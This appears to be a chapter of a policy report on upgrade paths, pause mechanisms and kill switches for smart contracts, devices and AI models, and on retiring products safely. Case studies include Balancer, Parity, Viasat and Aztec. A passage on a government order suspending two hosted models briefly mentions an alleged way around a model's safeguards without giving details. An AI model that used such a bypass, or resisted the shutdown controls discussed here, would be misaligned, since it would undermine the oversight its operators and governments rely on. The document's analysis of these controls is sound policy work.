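But a failed update is easier to treat than an attack. The update took about three minutes in a clinic, with the pacemaker in a backup mode that paced the heart at 67 beats a minute. For patients who depended on their pacemaker, the FDA advised doctors to consider doing the update where temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker were at hand. Staff there could treat the patient immediately if the update failed, whereas an attack could happen anywhere. The update is therefore reasonable for most patients even if attacks are considerably rarer than 1 in 33,000. The FDA left the decision to patients and their doctors, and recommended against replacing the pacemakers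 as a precaution. Surgery carries a risk of infection and other complications far above 1 in 33,000.

A small pilot would not have settled the question. With a failure rate of 0.003%, a pilot of 1,000 devices has a 3% chance of showing at least one complete failure. The maker would need about 100,000 devices for a 95% chance. Pilots are good at catching common faults, such as HP's recovery loops, if they include the hardware customers use. Protection against rare faults has to come from the fallback copy and from someone nearby who can help.

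### The management channel as a weapon

Each patient had to visit a clinic to get the pacemaker update, so no attacker could have used it to disable hundreds of thousands of devices at once. Makers of modems, routers and meters can't update each device in person, so they manage them remotely, and an intruder who gets control of the remote management channel can reach all of them.

On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network owned by the American company Viasat. They had broken into the part of the network used to manage customers' modems, and the modems executed their commands as if they came from the operator. Customers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe lost their connections, and a German manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.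 The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack.

In October 2023, more than 600,000 home and small-office routers on one American internet provider's network stopped working within three days. The provider served many rural areas, where people may have no other connection. Researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen concluded in a May 2024 report that someone had deliberately installed destructive firmware, but they could not establish how the attackers first got in. The provider had to replace the routers because they were beyond repair.

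Devices need to check the signature on new firmware, but that may not stop attacks like these, because an intruder who can send management commands may be able to erase a device's memory without installing anything. The hardware should therefore block all changes to the start-up code and the recovery copy once the device has started, regardless of who sends the command. An attack may still take the device offline, but the device can then reload its firmware from the protected copy, so the operator doesn't have to mail a replacement device to every customer.

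Devices can also stagger updates themselves. If each of 600,000 routers waits for a random time within two days before installing an update, about 12,500 will install it every hour. An operator that notices failures after three hours and stops the remaining updates loses about 37,500 routers. Spreading the update over two weeks reduces the loss to about 5,400, but genuine fixes then take a week to arrive on average, while attackers study the published fix. Smart contract developers face much the same dilemma with timelocks. Two days is probably better for a router, which strangers can attack over the internet, and two weeks for a meter that is harder to reach.

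The random wait works only if the attacker has to go through the normal update process. An attacker who has taken over a router's software can skip the wait, but can't remove a write lock built into the chip.

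## Adding a pause or a kill switch

A pause or kill switch can work within minutes because it only has to prevent further harm, whereas someone has to write and test an update before it can repair the artifact. A switch can also require less control over the artifact. For example, a key that pauses a smart contract doesn't need the power to withdraw its funds. But users lose the artifact's service when it stops, and an attacker, a government or a nervous operator may use the switch when stopping the artifact does more harm than good.

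### Four kinds of stop

People use the term "kill switch" for several different powers. A pause suspends some or all functions for everyone. A freeze blocks only particular accounts or assets. Permanent disablement shuts the artifact down for good. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also withdraw the service.

| | Who can trigger it | How fast | For how long | What users can still do |
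|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A few key holders, or an automatic monitor | Seconds to minutes | Until someone lifts it or a time limit passes | Withdraw their money, if the designers provided for it |
| Freeze | The issuer of a token, or the operators of a blockchain | Minutes to hours, since someone has to identify the accounts | Until someone lifts it | Everything, except for the people it targets |
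| Permanent disablement | Whoever controls the kill command | As soon as the command arrives | For good | Nothing, until they get a replacement |
| Withdrawal of a hosted service | The company, or a government with authority over it | Hours | Until the company restores access | Switch to another service |

### The Balancer theft

Balancer is an exchange that runs as smart contracts. Users deposit tokens in pools, and traders swap one token for another with the pools. On November 3, 2025, attackers began draining some of the pools by exploiting an error in how the code rounded numbers. Auditors at Trail of Bits had reported the error in a related type of pool in 2021 but could not determine whether it was exploitable. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) explains that few people in the industry considered rounding a serious risk at the time. Over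 the next few years, attackers learned to exploit such errors, while the code stayed the same.

The security company Hypernative was monitoring Balancer's contracts and had permission to pause some of them. Its system detected abnormal trades at 7:46 a.m. UTC, and about 20 minutes later every pool that could still be paused had been, according to Rekt's *Balancer*. ForkLog reports that the pause saved these version 6 pools from extensive losses.

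The version 5 pools had the same flaw, but the power to pause them had expired. In July 2023, Balancer had released the contract that creates these pools with a six-month pause window, which closed almost two years before the theft. About 35 minutes after the first alert, an outside security firm had counted $70.8 million in losses so far, and copycats joined the attack within the hour.

Balancer's own review put the total theft at $121.1 million, of which Balancer and its helpers protected or recovered $45.7 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. The company that developed the exchange later closed, and its co-founder blamed legal exposure from the theft (The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit*).

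This case shows the value of a pause unusually clearly, because the two sets of pools had the same flaw on the same morning but differed in whether anyone could stop them. The comparison may exaggerate that value slightly, since the attackers could have targeted the older pools first, knowing that nobody could pause them.

### How long the power to pause should last

Balancer had deliberately let its power to pause the contracts expire, because users would otherwise have to trust whoever controlled its governing group decades later. Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)* explains that the developers originally gave the central contract of version 2 a three-month pause window because they expected any serious flaw to appear by then. They now call this "hopelessly naive in retrospect".

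Balancer first warned of a critical flaw in some pools in August 2023, more than two years after release, and asked users to withdraw. It could not pause the affected pools, and attackers struck about a week later (The Block's *Balancer confirms exploit after previous warning of a vulnerability* (2023)). *Payload PR*, a 2024 governance proposal, concluded that being able to pause every pool would have prevented all the losses. It gave version 6 pools a four-year pause window, which runs until February 2028. Nobody could extend the window for existing version 5 pools.

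Four years may still be too short. Rekt reports that the company OpenZeppelin traced the rounding error to a change made in July 2021. A four-year window that opened then would have closed in July 2025, more than three months before the theft. The window also opens when developers release the contract that creates the pools, so a pool created in the third year has at most two years of protection.

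A fixed end date for pausing is a problem when a flaw is found just before it. If someone pauses a version 3 contract on the last day, the pause can last another six months, after which the contract resumes and nobody can pause it again. Because the developers can't repair an immutable contract, they can only use that time to get depositors' money out. Depositors who have lost interest or lost their keys will still be exposed when the contract resumes.

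At Lido, a service that pools users' ether to help run the Ethereum network, a pause initially lasts 21 days. That allows time for two consecutive votes (about ten days), a four-day timelock and seven days for analysis. The holders of the pause power must also confirm regularly, at first once a year, that they are still active, or the power lapses. This suits a contract that may run for decades, because active holders can keep the power, but it eventually expires if they lose the key. It doesn't protect against a stolen key, because the thief can confirm too.

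### Leaving users a way out

A pause that blocks withdrawals lets whoever controls it lock up everyone's money, though not take it. In Balancer's version 2, a hostile governing group could have paused the central contract and locked the deposits inside. In version 3, anyone can switch a paused pool into "recovery mode", which allows proportional withdrawals, so someone who owns 2% of a pool can withdraw 2% of each token in it. The calculation needs no prices, so an error in the pricing code can't distort it.

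*Payload PR* warns that someone could coerce the key holders into pausing the pools and then removing everyone else's right to restart them. With recovery mode, that person could shut down trading but could not trap deposits, which is a tolerable worst case for an exchange.

A pause would be less tolerable for a lending service. Borrowers have to add collateral when prices fall, and if a pause prevents this, they may lose their collateral as soon as the service resumes. Developers need to let borrowers make repayments and add collateral during a pause, or give them time to catch up afterwards. An attacker may still be able to exploit any function left running, so these functions need the most careful checks.

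### Who should hold the key

An emergency group has to act quickly. Balancer's *Emergency subDAO* describes a group of seven signers that used to need four signatures to act and now needs three. If each signer independently has a 50% chance of responding within ten minutes, this change raises the chance of getting enough signatures in that time from 50% to 77%.

The lower threshold makes theft easier. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gets enough keys rises from about 0.02% to 0.38%. That added risk is worth taking for keys that can only pause a contract, though it wouldn't be for keys that can replace its code. Balancer also removed the group's power to permanently switch off one function, because the group didn't need that power in an emergency and a thief could have misused it.

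Even three people take time to wake up and agree, so some projects let software trigger the pause. In *Balancer V3 Hypernative Pause Module Enablement* (January 2026), Hypernative proposed extending its automatic pause to Balancer's version 3. The software would watch for attacks in progress and for newly deployed contracts that appear to target Balancer. Hypernative (2026) reports that in May 2026 its system flagged an attacker's contract and paused another project, Parallel, within seconds, before any money was lost. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and Parallel noted that a second safeguard would have stopped the attack anyway.

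### The cost of a false alarm

In June 2023, someone reported a possible flaw that Balancer's developers could neither confirm nor rule out. The emergency group put all pools of the affected type into recovery mode, in which trading continued but Balancer stopped collecting its fees. The developers came to believe that many of the pools were safe, but the group could only switch recovery mode on, not off. Restoring normal operation would have meant waiting one to two weeks for a governance decision, according to *Grant emergencyDAO disable recovery mode on Weighted and ComposableStable pools*, a proposal to let the group switch it off. Balancer later gave the group that power.

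Whether to pause on weak evidence depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that a pause would prevent, and *C* the cost of pausing for nothing. Pausing is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a pool could lose $50 million and an unnecessary pause would cost $50,000 in lost fees and user annoyance. The operators should then pause whenever the alarm has more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. An exchange's deposits usually far exceed a day's fees, so it should pause readily. The calculation changes if pauses become frequent, because users will leave an exchange they can't rely on. An attacker can cause such pauses by triggering an automatic monitor with activity that only looks dangerous.

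### Freezing a thief's accounts

A freeze can sometimes recover money that has already left the contract, which a pause can't do. During the Balancer theft, the company behind the Sonic blockchain froze wallets linked to the suspected attacker. StakeWise, which issues the osETH token, took back about $19 million worth, or 73.5% of the osETH the attacker had stolen.

A freeze does less collateral damage than a pause because innocent users can carry on. It depends on identifying the right accounts before the thief moves the money, and the owner of a wrongly frozen account bears all the harm. The power to take tokens back from a thief can also be used against anyone else. StakeWise's users benefited from it that day, but they now know that the issuer's signers can take tokens from them too.

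### Rescues by the whole network

When a contract has no pause or kill switch, the people who run the blockchain may be able to stop it. After the DAO theft in 2016, Ethereum's community changed the ledger to return investors' money. Berachain, a much smaller network, did something similar in November 2025, because an exchange on it used Balancer's code. The computers that maintain the network halted it while its developers prepared an emergency change (The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025)). Rekt reports that users' $12.86 million was recovered.

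Everyone else on Berachain lost the use of the network in the meantime, including people who had never heard of the exchange. Operators of a small network who know each other can agree on a halt quickly. Ethereum's community found it much harder to agree in its next big case, which began with an accidental kill switch.

### Parity's accidental kill switch

In 2017, Parity offered wallets that required several people to approve each payment. To save space, the wallets relied on one shared contract, called a library, for most of their code, much as a proxy relies on its logic contract. The library had a function that let its owner destroy it. Ethereum users often destroyed contracts they no longer needed to reduce the load on the network (Fortune, 2017).

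Parity had never completed the library's set-up, so the library had no owner. In early November 2017, a user called devops199 claimed ownership of the library and then destroyed it, apparently without understanding what it was. According to Parity's review, which Sophos quotes, 587 wallets could no longer move their money. They held 513,774 ether, worth about $160 million at the time, according to CoinDesk's *Parity Team Publishes Postmortem on $160 Million Ether Freeze*.

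In August, another user had pointed out the problem and recommended completing the set-up, according to the law firm Proskauer. Parity treated the suggestion as an improvement for a later update.

The owners still had their keys, and nobody had stolen their money. But the wallets could not switch to a different library, so only a change to Ethereum itself could restore them. In 2018, *EIP-999* proposed restoring the library in a corrected form that nobody could claim or destroy. Opponents worried about the precedent, and a week-long community vote went against the proposal. The frozen ether was by then worth about $318 million (Bitcoinist).

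Ethereum's community restored the DAO investors' money after a theft but did not restore Parity customers' money after an accident, even though no attacker was there to dispute their claim. Developers can't predict whether a community will agree to restore lost money. Since March 2024, Ethereum has prevented contracts from deleting their code once they are in use, which rules out an exact repeat of the Parity accident. Developers can still write a permanent off switch into a contract, but they should do so only if users can withdraw their money after someone uses it. A component that many contracts share should not have one.

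### Kill switches in devices

A remote lock can greatly reduce what a stolen device is worth to the thief, though it does not bring the device back. In 2022, Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. CNN reported in May of that year that the thieves could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source said that the thieves were looking for people who could bypass the lock, and that they could still sell the machines for parts.

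The rightful owner wanted that lock to work, but a kill switch in an AI chip would mainly serve a government, and the person holding the chip would want to defeat it. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but it can't retrieve a chip that smugglers have taken there. In May 2025, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require manufacturers to help locate smuggled chips. The bill also leaves room for later measures such as remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a proposal for chips that check their location and restrict their own startup.

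Supporters want a way to stop smuggling after chips are beyond the reach of customs officers. If a chip doesn't work in a forbidden country, nobody there has much reason to buy it. The harvesters in Chechnya are some evidence for this argument, though a state with skilled engineers would try harder than the thieves did to break the lock.

NVIDIA, which makes most of these chips, published its objections, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in August 2025. Its chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and the company argues that a control built into all of them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. NVIDIA accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because these are optional and the owner controls them.

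NVIDIA also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the messages it encrypted. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence undermined public trust.

NVIDIA's best argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. The switch is a channel that reaches every device, and the attack on Viasat showed how much damage an intruder can do through one. A stolen kill command could stop every chip, even though only a small share would ever be smuggled. The comparison to the Clipper chip is looser, because that chip exposed secrets rather than disabling anything.

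NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in selling to China, where regulators had just summoned it over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*). The company denied that its chips contained any such features. The episode supports NVIDIA's claim that even the suspicion of a switch drives customers away, but it isn't evidence for or against the security argument.

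None of this rules out a location check that only reports where a chip is. If that check fails, the government gets a wrong answer but the hospital's scanner keeps running. A location check that the chip must pass to start up is much closer to a kill switch, because an error about the location turns the chip off.

A maker that builds a kill switch can limit the damage if someone hijacks it. Each device could accept only commands addressed to it individually, and the machine that signs those commands could be limited to, say, a hundred a day. An intruder in the maker's network could then disable a hundred devices before someone notices, instead of a million. The maker also has to decide what a device does when it receives no signal. If it runs until it receives a kill command, it will keep running after the maker loses the key or goes out of business. If it instead needs a new permit every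 month, it will stop then too, even if people depend on it. Monthly permits are harder for a smuggler to defeat, since blocking the signal doesn't keep the device running, but they are a poor choice for equipment meant to outlast its manufacturer.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order that cited national security and suspended all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer, and left its other models running (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

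The government had asked for something like a freeze, which would not have affected American users. Anthropic withdrew the service from everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality. A stop will affect everyone if the operator can't separate its targets from other users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig has since told companies to consider whether they need nationality checks (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

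Anthropic complied but disagreed. It understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any such trick. It supported the government's power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

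The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders have only Anthropic's description of the evidence and can't tell whether the alarm was false. The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, according to the policy organisation Aspen Digital. Customers had lost access to the two models for 18 days but could use others in the meantime. A bill introduced in July would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down.

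Whatever its merits, the withdrawal worked. A service that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people was unavailable everywhere within hours, and it could return less than three weeks later. Neither the withdrawal nor the return would have been possible if the weights had been published.

Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM 2 in 2024 is the best test of whether a released model can be recalled. Microsoft acted within hours of the release, without a government order, and nobody contested its decision. But other people had already copied the model, and a version was still online a year later. A government order to Microsoft would not have helped, because the company had already done everything it could. A government could have ordered websites in its own country to remove the copies, but it could not have switched off copies on private computers. A kill switch built into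 the model would not have worked either, because weights are only numbers, and anyone who runs them can choose software that ignores the switch.

WizardLM 2 was not especially dangerous, so the failed recall did little harm. A failed recall of a later model may do more. In June, the US government could cut off worldwide access to Mythos 5 in an evening. No government can do that to a comparable model once its developer has published the weights.

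Some users will see this as an advantage. Aspen Digital notes that organisations now have to plan for losing access to the leading models at short notice, whether a government or the provider cuts them off. A hospital or security team with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't face that risk. But publishing the weights gives criminals the same permanent access. A developer that thinks it might ever need to stop a model has to keep the weights on its own servers.

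### Upgrade paths and stops compared

A stop is most useful when a repair or an orderly exit can follow. Developers who can build only one of the two mechanisms can use the table to compare what they would lose with each if something went wrong. The table includes hosted models for contrast with open weights.

| Mechanism | What it remedies | How someone can abuse it | What a false alarm costs | If the key is lost or stolen |
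|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract:** upgrade path | Flaws in the code, before or after an attack | Replace the rules and take the deposits | An unnecessary upgrade, which may add a new flaw | Lost: nobody can repair the contract. Stolen: the thief can take everything, after any timelock |
| **Contract:** pause | An attack in progress | Shut down the service, or trap deposits if withdrawals stop too | Lost trading and fees; possibly lost collateral in a lending service | Lost: nobody can stop the next attack, or lift a pause that has no time limit. Stolen: the service stops, but the money is safe if users can withdraw |
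| **Open-weight model:** corrected version | Flaws, for people who choose to switch | Publish a tampered version under the developer's name | Wasted work | Lost: the developer can publish from a new account. Stolen: tampered copies spread and nobody can recall them |
| **Open-weight model:** removing the download | Some new downloads, but no existing copies | Pressure websites into removing useful models | New users have to find another copy | Lost: the website can remove the files itself. Stolen: the page disappears until the developer restores it |
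| **Hosted model:** withdrawal | All use through the developer's service | Cut off customers for political or commercial reasons | Every customer loses the model until it returns | Lost: the developer can still shut down its own servers. Stolen: an outage until the developer regains control |
| **Firmware:** upgrade path | Flaws in the rewritable code | Install hostile code on every device within reach | A risky update for no benefit | Lost: no more repairs without a reserve key. Stolen: the thief can sign malicious updates |
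| **Device:** kill switch | Theft, smuggling or a dangerous malfunction | Disable other people's equipment, possibly all at once | Anything from an idle harvester to a failed medical device | Lost: the maker can't lock or unlock devices, and those that need regular permits stop. Stolen: the thief can disable every device within reach |

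## Managing artifacts after support ends

An upgrade path or a pause function is useful only while someone is there to use it. Companies run out of money, close products or move on to newer ones, but their contracts still hold deposits and their routers still carry traffic. Protecting these artifacts then falls to people who can't change them, such as owners, network operators and sometimes friendly hackers. How hard their job is depends largely on how the maker ended support.

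### Two thefts from retired contracts

Aztec Connect, a privacy rollup that Aztec Labs built for Ethereum, hid the payments of more than 100,000 users. In March 2023, the company announced that it would retire the rollup because it couldn't support it while building a successor. In *A giant leap toward a fully programmable encrypted zkRollup* (2023), Aztec promised users a year of withdrawals without fees. The company planned to stop running the sequencer, the software that collects transactions into batches, on March 31, 2024, and then give up its permissions over the contract.

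Rekt's *Aztec Connect* reports that Aztec Labs gave up the admin keys in April 2024, after which nobody could pause or change the contract. It still held deposits worth more than $2 million at 2026 prices.

On June 14, 2026, an attacker used a flaw in how the contract checked batches to withdraw about $2.19 million. Aztec Labs noticed within four minutes but could only publish a statement. The next morning, a second attacker used the same flaw to take about $88,000 the first had left. On June 17, someone used a different flaw to take about $2.2 million from another Aztec contract, which nobody could pause either. That contract belonged to an older product, for which Aztec had published a migration guide in June 2022.

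In 2023, the company paid a $450,000 bounty for a critical flaw in the same code as Aztec Connect and was able to repair it because it still had the keys.

Rekt also says the 2026 flaw may have come from the contract's last upgrade, in April 2024, which reportedly had no outside audit. Either way, a team about to give up its keys should check its final upgrade as thoroughly as it would a new immutable contract.

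### What an orderly retirement needs

Aztec Labs handled much of Aztec Connect's retirement well. It gave a year's notice, with a date for each step, and published all the code so that others could keep the system running, but millions of dollars remained in the contracts.

The dates for the older product were less clear. In a thread on Aztec's forum, *Is it normal that the blockchain has not been producing blocks* (2024), users complained that their withdrawals had been stuck since January 12, 2024. One thought Aztec had promised to process transactions until March 31, but that date applied only to Aztec Connect. A member of the team replied that the older product's website had listed July 8, 2023 as the end date. A user who had put off withdrawing because transaction fees were high wrote, "now I'm stuck". A company that retires several similar products should give each one its own deadline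 and show it wherever users see their balance.

Users also need a way to withdraw their funds without the company's help. Aztec had warned that withdrawals would become "highly technical" once its sequencer stopped, and it published software for users of the older product to withdraw by themselves. Two people in the thread tried this software and got stuck at the step that builds a cryptographic proof. The team asked one of them how powerful their computer was. While its engineers are still employed, a company can find such problems by switching off its servers for a week and watching whether ordinary users can withdraw.

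Some users will never respond, because they have died, lost their keys or forgotten about the money. Aztec's notice contained no plan for their deposits. The company presumably couldn't return them, since the system was designed to hide who owned them.

A company could keep the keys until the remaining balance falls below a set amount, instead of giving them up on a fixed date. It would then have to keep paying to monitor the contract and protect the keys. If the contract has, for example, a 5% chance of being robbed each year, leaving $2 million in it costs users $100,000 a year on average, which would justify a modest budget for this work. A company can do the same calculation with its own estimate of the risk.

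Developers could also use the last upgrade to remove everything except withdrawals. For an ordinary savings contract, they could record each user's final balance and leave a payout function short enough that they could realistically prove it correct. This is harder for a private system, because owners have to prove their claims without a public list of balances, and some of the complicated code has to remain. Developers of such a system should therefore design the final withdrawal function before they accept the first deposit.

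The company could also transfer unclaimed money to a trustee after, say, ten years. But whoever can move unclaimed deposits can steal them, and a trustee who may eventually keep the money has a reason to make claims difficult. Users should know about this arrangement when they deposit, and the code should enforce the waiting period.

### Rescuing money from a contract nobody controls

If a flaw lets any stranger empty a contract, a friendly hacker can use it to take the money first and return it to its owners. The Aztec thefts left time for this. The second theft used the same flaw as the first and began about fifteen and a half hours later. The older contract held its $2.2 million for three more days, though a rescuer would have needed to find a new flaw to reach it.

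According to Rekt, the security company Blockaid flagged the first attacker's preparations about six minutes before the theft. With a working pause function, that might have been enough time to stop it. But a volunteer would have very little time to understand the flaw and decide whether taking $2 million of other people's money could lead to prosecution.

A project can remove much of that doubt by authorising rescues in advance. Its terms should state when a rescuer may act (for instance, only once an attack has begun), where the money must go and how soon, and what the reward is. A 10% reward for rescuing the older contract's deposits would have been about $220,000. A thief would have kept ten times as much, so the reward attracts people who already prefer to stay within the law.

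The project has to arrange for the rescue of depositors' money before it retires. Once the company has given up its role, it is unclear who can give a rescuer permission on the depositors' behalf, and the rescuer may have nobody to hand the money to. Someone also has to check claims afterwards, which is particularly difficult when the contract hid its users' identities.

A rescue can also go wrong if others see the rescuer's transaction before it takes effect and copy it, or if the rescuer keeps the money. Rescue is therefore a last resort for a contract that already has a serious flaw, and it does not replace withdrawing deposits while the company still exists.

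### Old exploits and a million reachable devices

Retired contracts are easy to find because the blockchain lists them, but nobody has a complete list of old routers and cameras or of their flaws. When researchers report a flaw in one model, the maker is supposed to work out which other models share it. *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street* (Tay, Nath and colleagues, 2026) measures how often makers fail to do this.

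The team, mostly at Arizona State University, collected 9,156 firmware images from eight manufacturers. They managed to run 3,569 of them, from 566 router and camera models, in software that imitates the hardware. They tried 54 publicly known exploits from 2010 to 2025 on every image. Twenty-six came from an existing collection, and the researchers wrote the other 28 from public descriptions, choosing flaws that an average programmer could write an exploit for in less than a day. An exploit counted if it took control of the simulated device or crashed its software in the expected way.

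| | Number |
|---|---|
| Models tested | 566 |
| Models vulnerable to at least one exploit | 312 |
| Models with a flaw that nobody had disclosed for that model | 290 |
| Models with such a flaw in their latest firmware | 181 |
| Devices of those 181 models reachable on the internet | About 1.04 million |

The researchers found 467 combinations of a model and an exploit that worked on it, 422 of them undisclosed. They counted devices once a week for four weeks in 2025 with ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected equipment. The uncertainty range for the last row is 0.84 to 1.24 million. Owners of these devices can install every available update and still be vulnerable to an attack that anyone can look up.

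Some of the 422 cases are probably wrong. The researchers rechecked a random sample of 60 by hand and confirmed 47, which suggests that about 330 of the 422 are correct. Nine of the other 13 were different flaws that nobody had reported for those devices, so most of the affected devices were still vulnerable. The figure of 1.04 million may be too low, because ZoomEye can't see most devices behind a home router or firewall, and the team tried only 54 exploits even though thousands of flaws are known.

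Most of the 467 working combinations (328) appeared after the manufacturer had stopped supporting the model. New ones kept appearing, and the pace slowed only three or four years after support ended. When manufacturers did admit that a model was vulnerable, they patched it in 54 cases and left it unpatched in 53, usually because support had ended.

Of the 312 vulnerable models, 139 were still supported when a working exploit became public. Manufacturers never disclosed or repaired the flaw in 109 of those models, and about 850,000 of the affected devices are still online. A longer support period alone would not have protected their owners.

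Neglecting old models can also harm the buyers of new ones, because manufacturers reuse code. Researchers had reported a flaw in an Asus router that was no longer supported, and Tay and colleagues found no sign that Asus had announced or fixed it. A newer model, which received updates until December 2024, had the same flaw. About 60% of the functions in the two routers' web software were nearly identical. A manufacturer that receives a report about a flaw in a retired product should therefore at least test its current products for the same flaw.

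### Publishing a flaw that nobody will fix

Researchers customarily give a maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then usually publish it whether or not a fix exists. The deadline puts pressure on the maker, and owners learn from the publication that they need to update or protect themselves. If no update is coming and the list of affected models is incomplete, attackers learn how to exploit all the vulnerable devices, while many owners of unlisted models wrongly conclude that theirs are safe.

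A simple model shows when publication still helps. Let *r* be the chance that attackers would discover and use the flaw without any publication, and *a* the share of devices that owners protect because of it. Suppose, pessimistically, that attackers reach every device that remains unprotected once they know the flaw. Without publication, they compromise a share *r* of the devices on average, and with publication they compromise 1 − *a*. Publication therefore reduces the harm when

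*a* > 1 − *r*.

If attackers have a 30% chance of finding the flaw themselves, publishing it is worthwhile only if more than 70% of devices are protected. If they have a 90% chance, more than 10% is enough.

An incomplete list limits how high *a* can be. Tay and colleagues found about 250,000 reachable devices with disclosed flaws, compared with 1.04 million that had undisclosed flaws in their latest firmware. If a typical announcement covered the same share of vulnerable devices, about 19%, and every owner who received a warning acted on it, publication would still help only if *r* were above 81%.

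This is a serious argument against publishing routinely, but a weak argument for secrecy. AI is raising *r* because attackers can now search old firmware themselves with little effort. Publication also helps people the model leaves out, such as internet providers that can block an attack and buyers choosing their next router. Researchers can also raise the maximum value of *a* by finding more of the affected device models before they publish.

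Tay and colleagues want both researchers and manufacturers to do more. They explicitly reject the conclusion that researchers should stop disclosing flaws, but they don't argue for publishing everything either. They think manufacturers should acknowledge every vulnerable model, including those they will never repair, and reduce support gradually rather than all at once. They are reporting the unrepaired flaws in supported devices to the manufacturers.

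When no repair is coming, the most useful announcement lists every affected model and explains how to replace or isolate it. Researchers can leave out the working exploit, which helps attackers far more than it helps the owner of an old camera. Skilled attackers may reconstruct it from the description, but less skilled ones will find that harder. Compiling the list also takes effort. Tay's team spent about 32 person-months assembling its data, which others will be able to reuse once the team releases them.

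### The backlog of flaws that AI has found

Even software that people still support has a long backlog of unrepaired flaws, as Project Glasswing showed. The security company VulnCheck regularly analyses the public ledger in which Anthropic lists its models' findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings on November 2, of which 7,349 were in the ledger. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 5,276 of the ledger's entries remained after VulnCheck removed duplicates and withdrawn reports:

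- Maintainers had received 4,866 that the ledger did not mark as fixed.
- Anthropic had not yet reported 193.
- The ledger marked 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in September.

Anthropic's own total of 629 patches is nearly three times as high, probably because of delayed disclosure. Anthropic reveals a finding's details only after its disclosure period ends (*About this dashboard*, 2026), so the ledger may still list a flaw as reported when it already has a patch. Depending on the count, between 88% and 96% of the reported flaws have no known repair.

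Many reported flaws may not need a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could follow, he rejected 19 as not being security flaws and confirmed six as minor, while nine were still awaiting a decision. VulnCheck also found evidence that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. The backlog of reports is a poor measure of danger, but it shows how little time maintainers have to spare. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's own reviewers as a bottleneck too.

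Clearing the backlog makes unsupported products more dangerous, even though it makes supported ones safer. Manufacturers build routers and cameras largely from open-source components, and Anthropic's dashboard includes flaws in dnsmasq, a small networking program that many home routers run. When maintainers fix such a component, a supported router can get the fix in its next update, but an unsupported one keeps the flaw, which the fix has revealed.

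AI could perhaps write the missing patches for abandoned products. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two mid-2026 models on repairing six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely removed every way of exploiting a flaw without changing how the software behaved. Newer models may do better. The larger obstacle is that a well-designed device accepts only firmware its maker has signed, so even a perfect patch from someone else won't install. A maker could use its last update to let owners install other firmware after pressing a button on the device. Anyone who can touch the device could then do the same, which is usually acceptable for a home router but not for an electricity meter on an outside wall.

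### Replacing old devices on a schedule

Only replacing the device removes its flaws, though the new device may have flaws of its own. In February 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to replace unsupported "edge devices", which connect a network to the outside world and include routers, firewalls and wireless access points. CISA considers a device unsupported when its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or releases security updates for it. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) warns that state-backed hackers use these devices to reach newer systems behind them.

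The order, Binding Operational Directive 26-02, sets the following schedule, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*.

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Install available updates, unless this would break a critical function |
| 3 months (May 2026) | Find all their devices that are on CISA's list of unsupported equipment |
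| 12 months (February 2027) | Remove and replace devices whose support had already ended |
| 18 months (August 2027) | Remove all other unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 24 months (February 2028) | Have a permanent process for spotting devices before their support ends |

The order of the steps makes sense for any organisation. An agency can't replace a router it doesn't know it has, and without the last step it would soon accumulate old devices again. CISA and the White House budget office monitor agencies' progress, but CISA can't fine those that miss a deadline.

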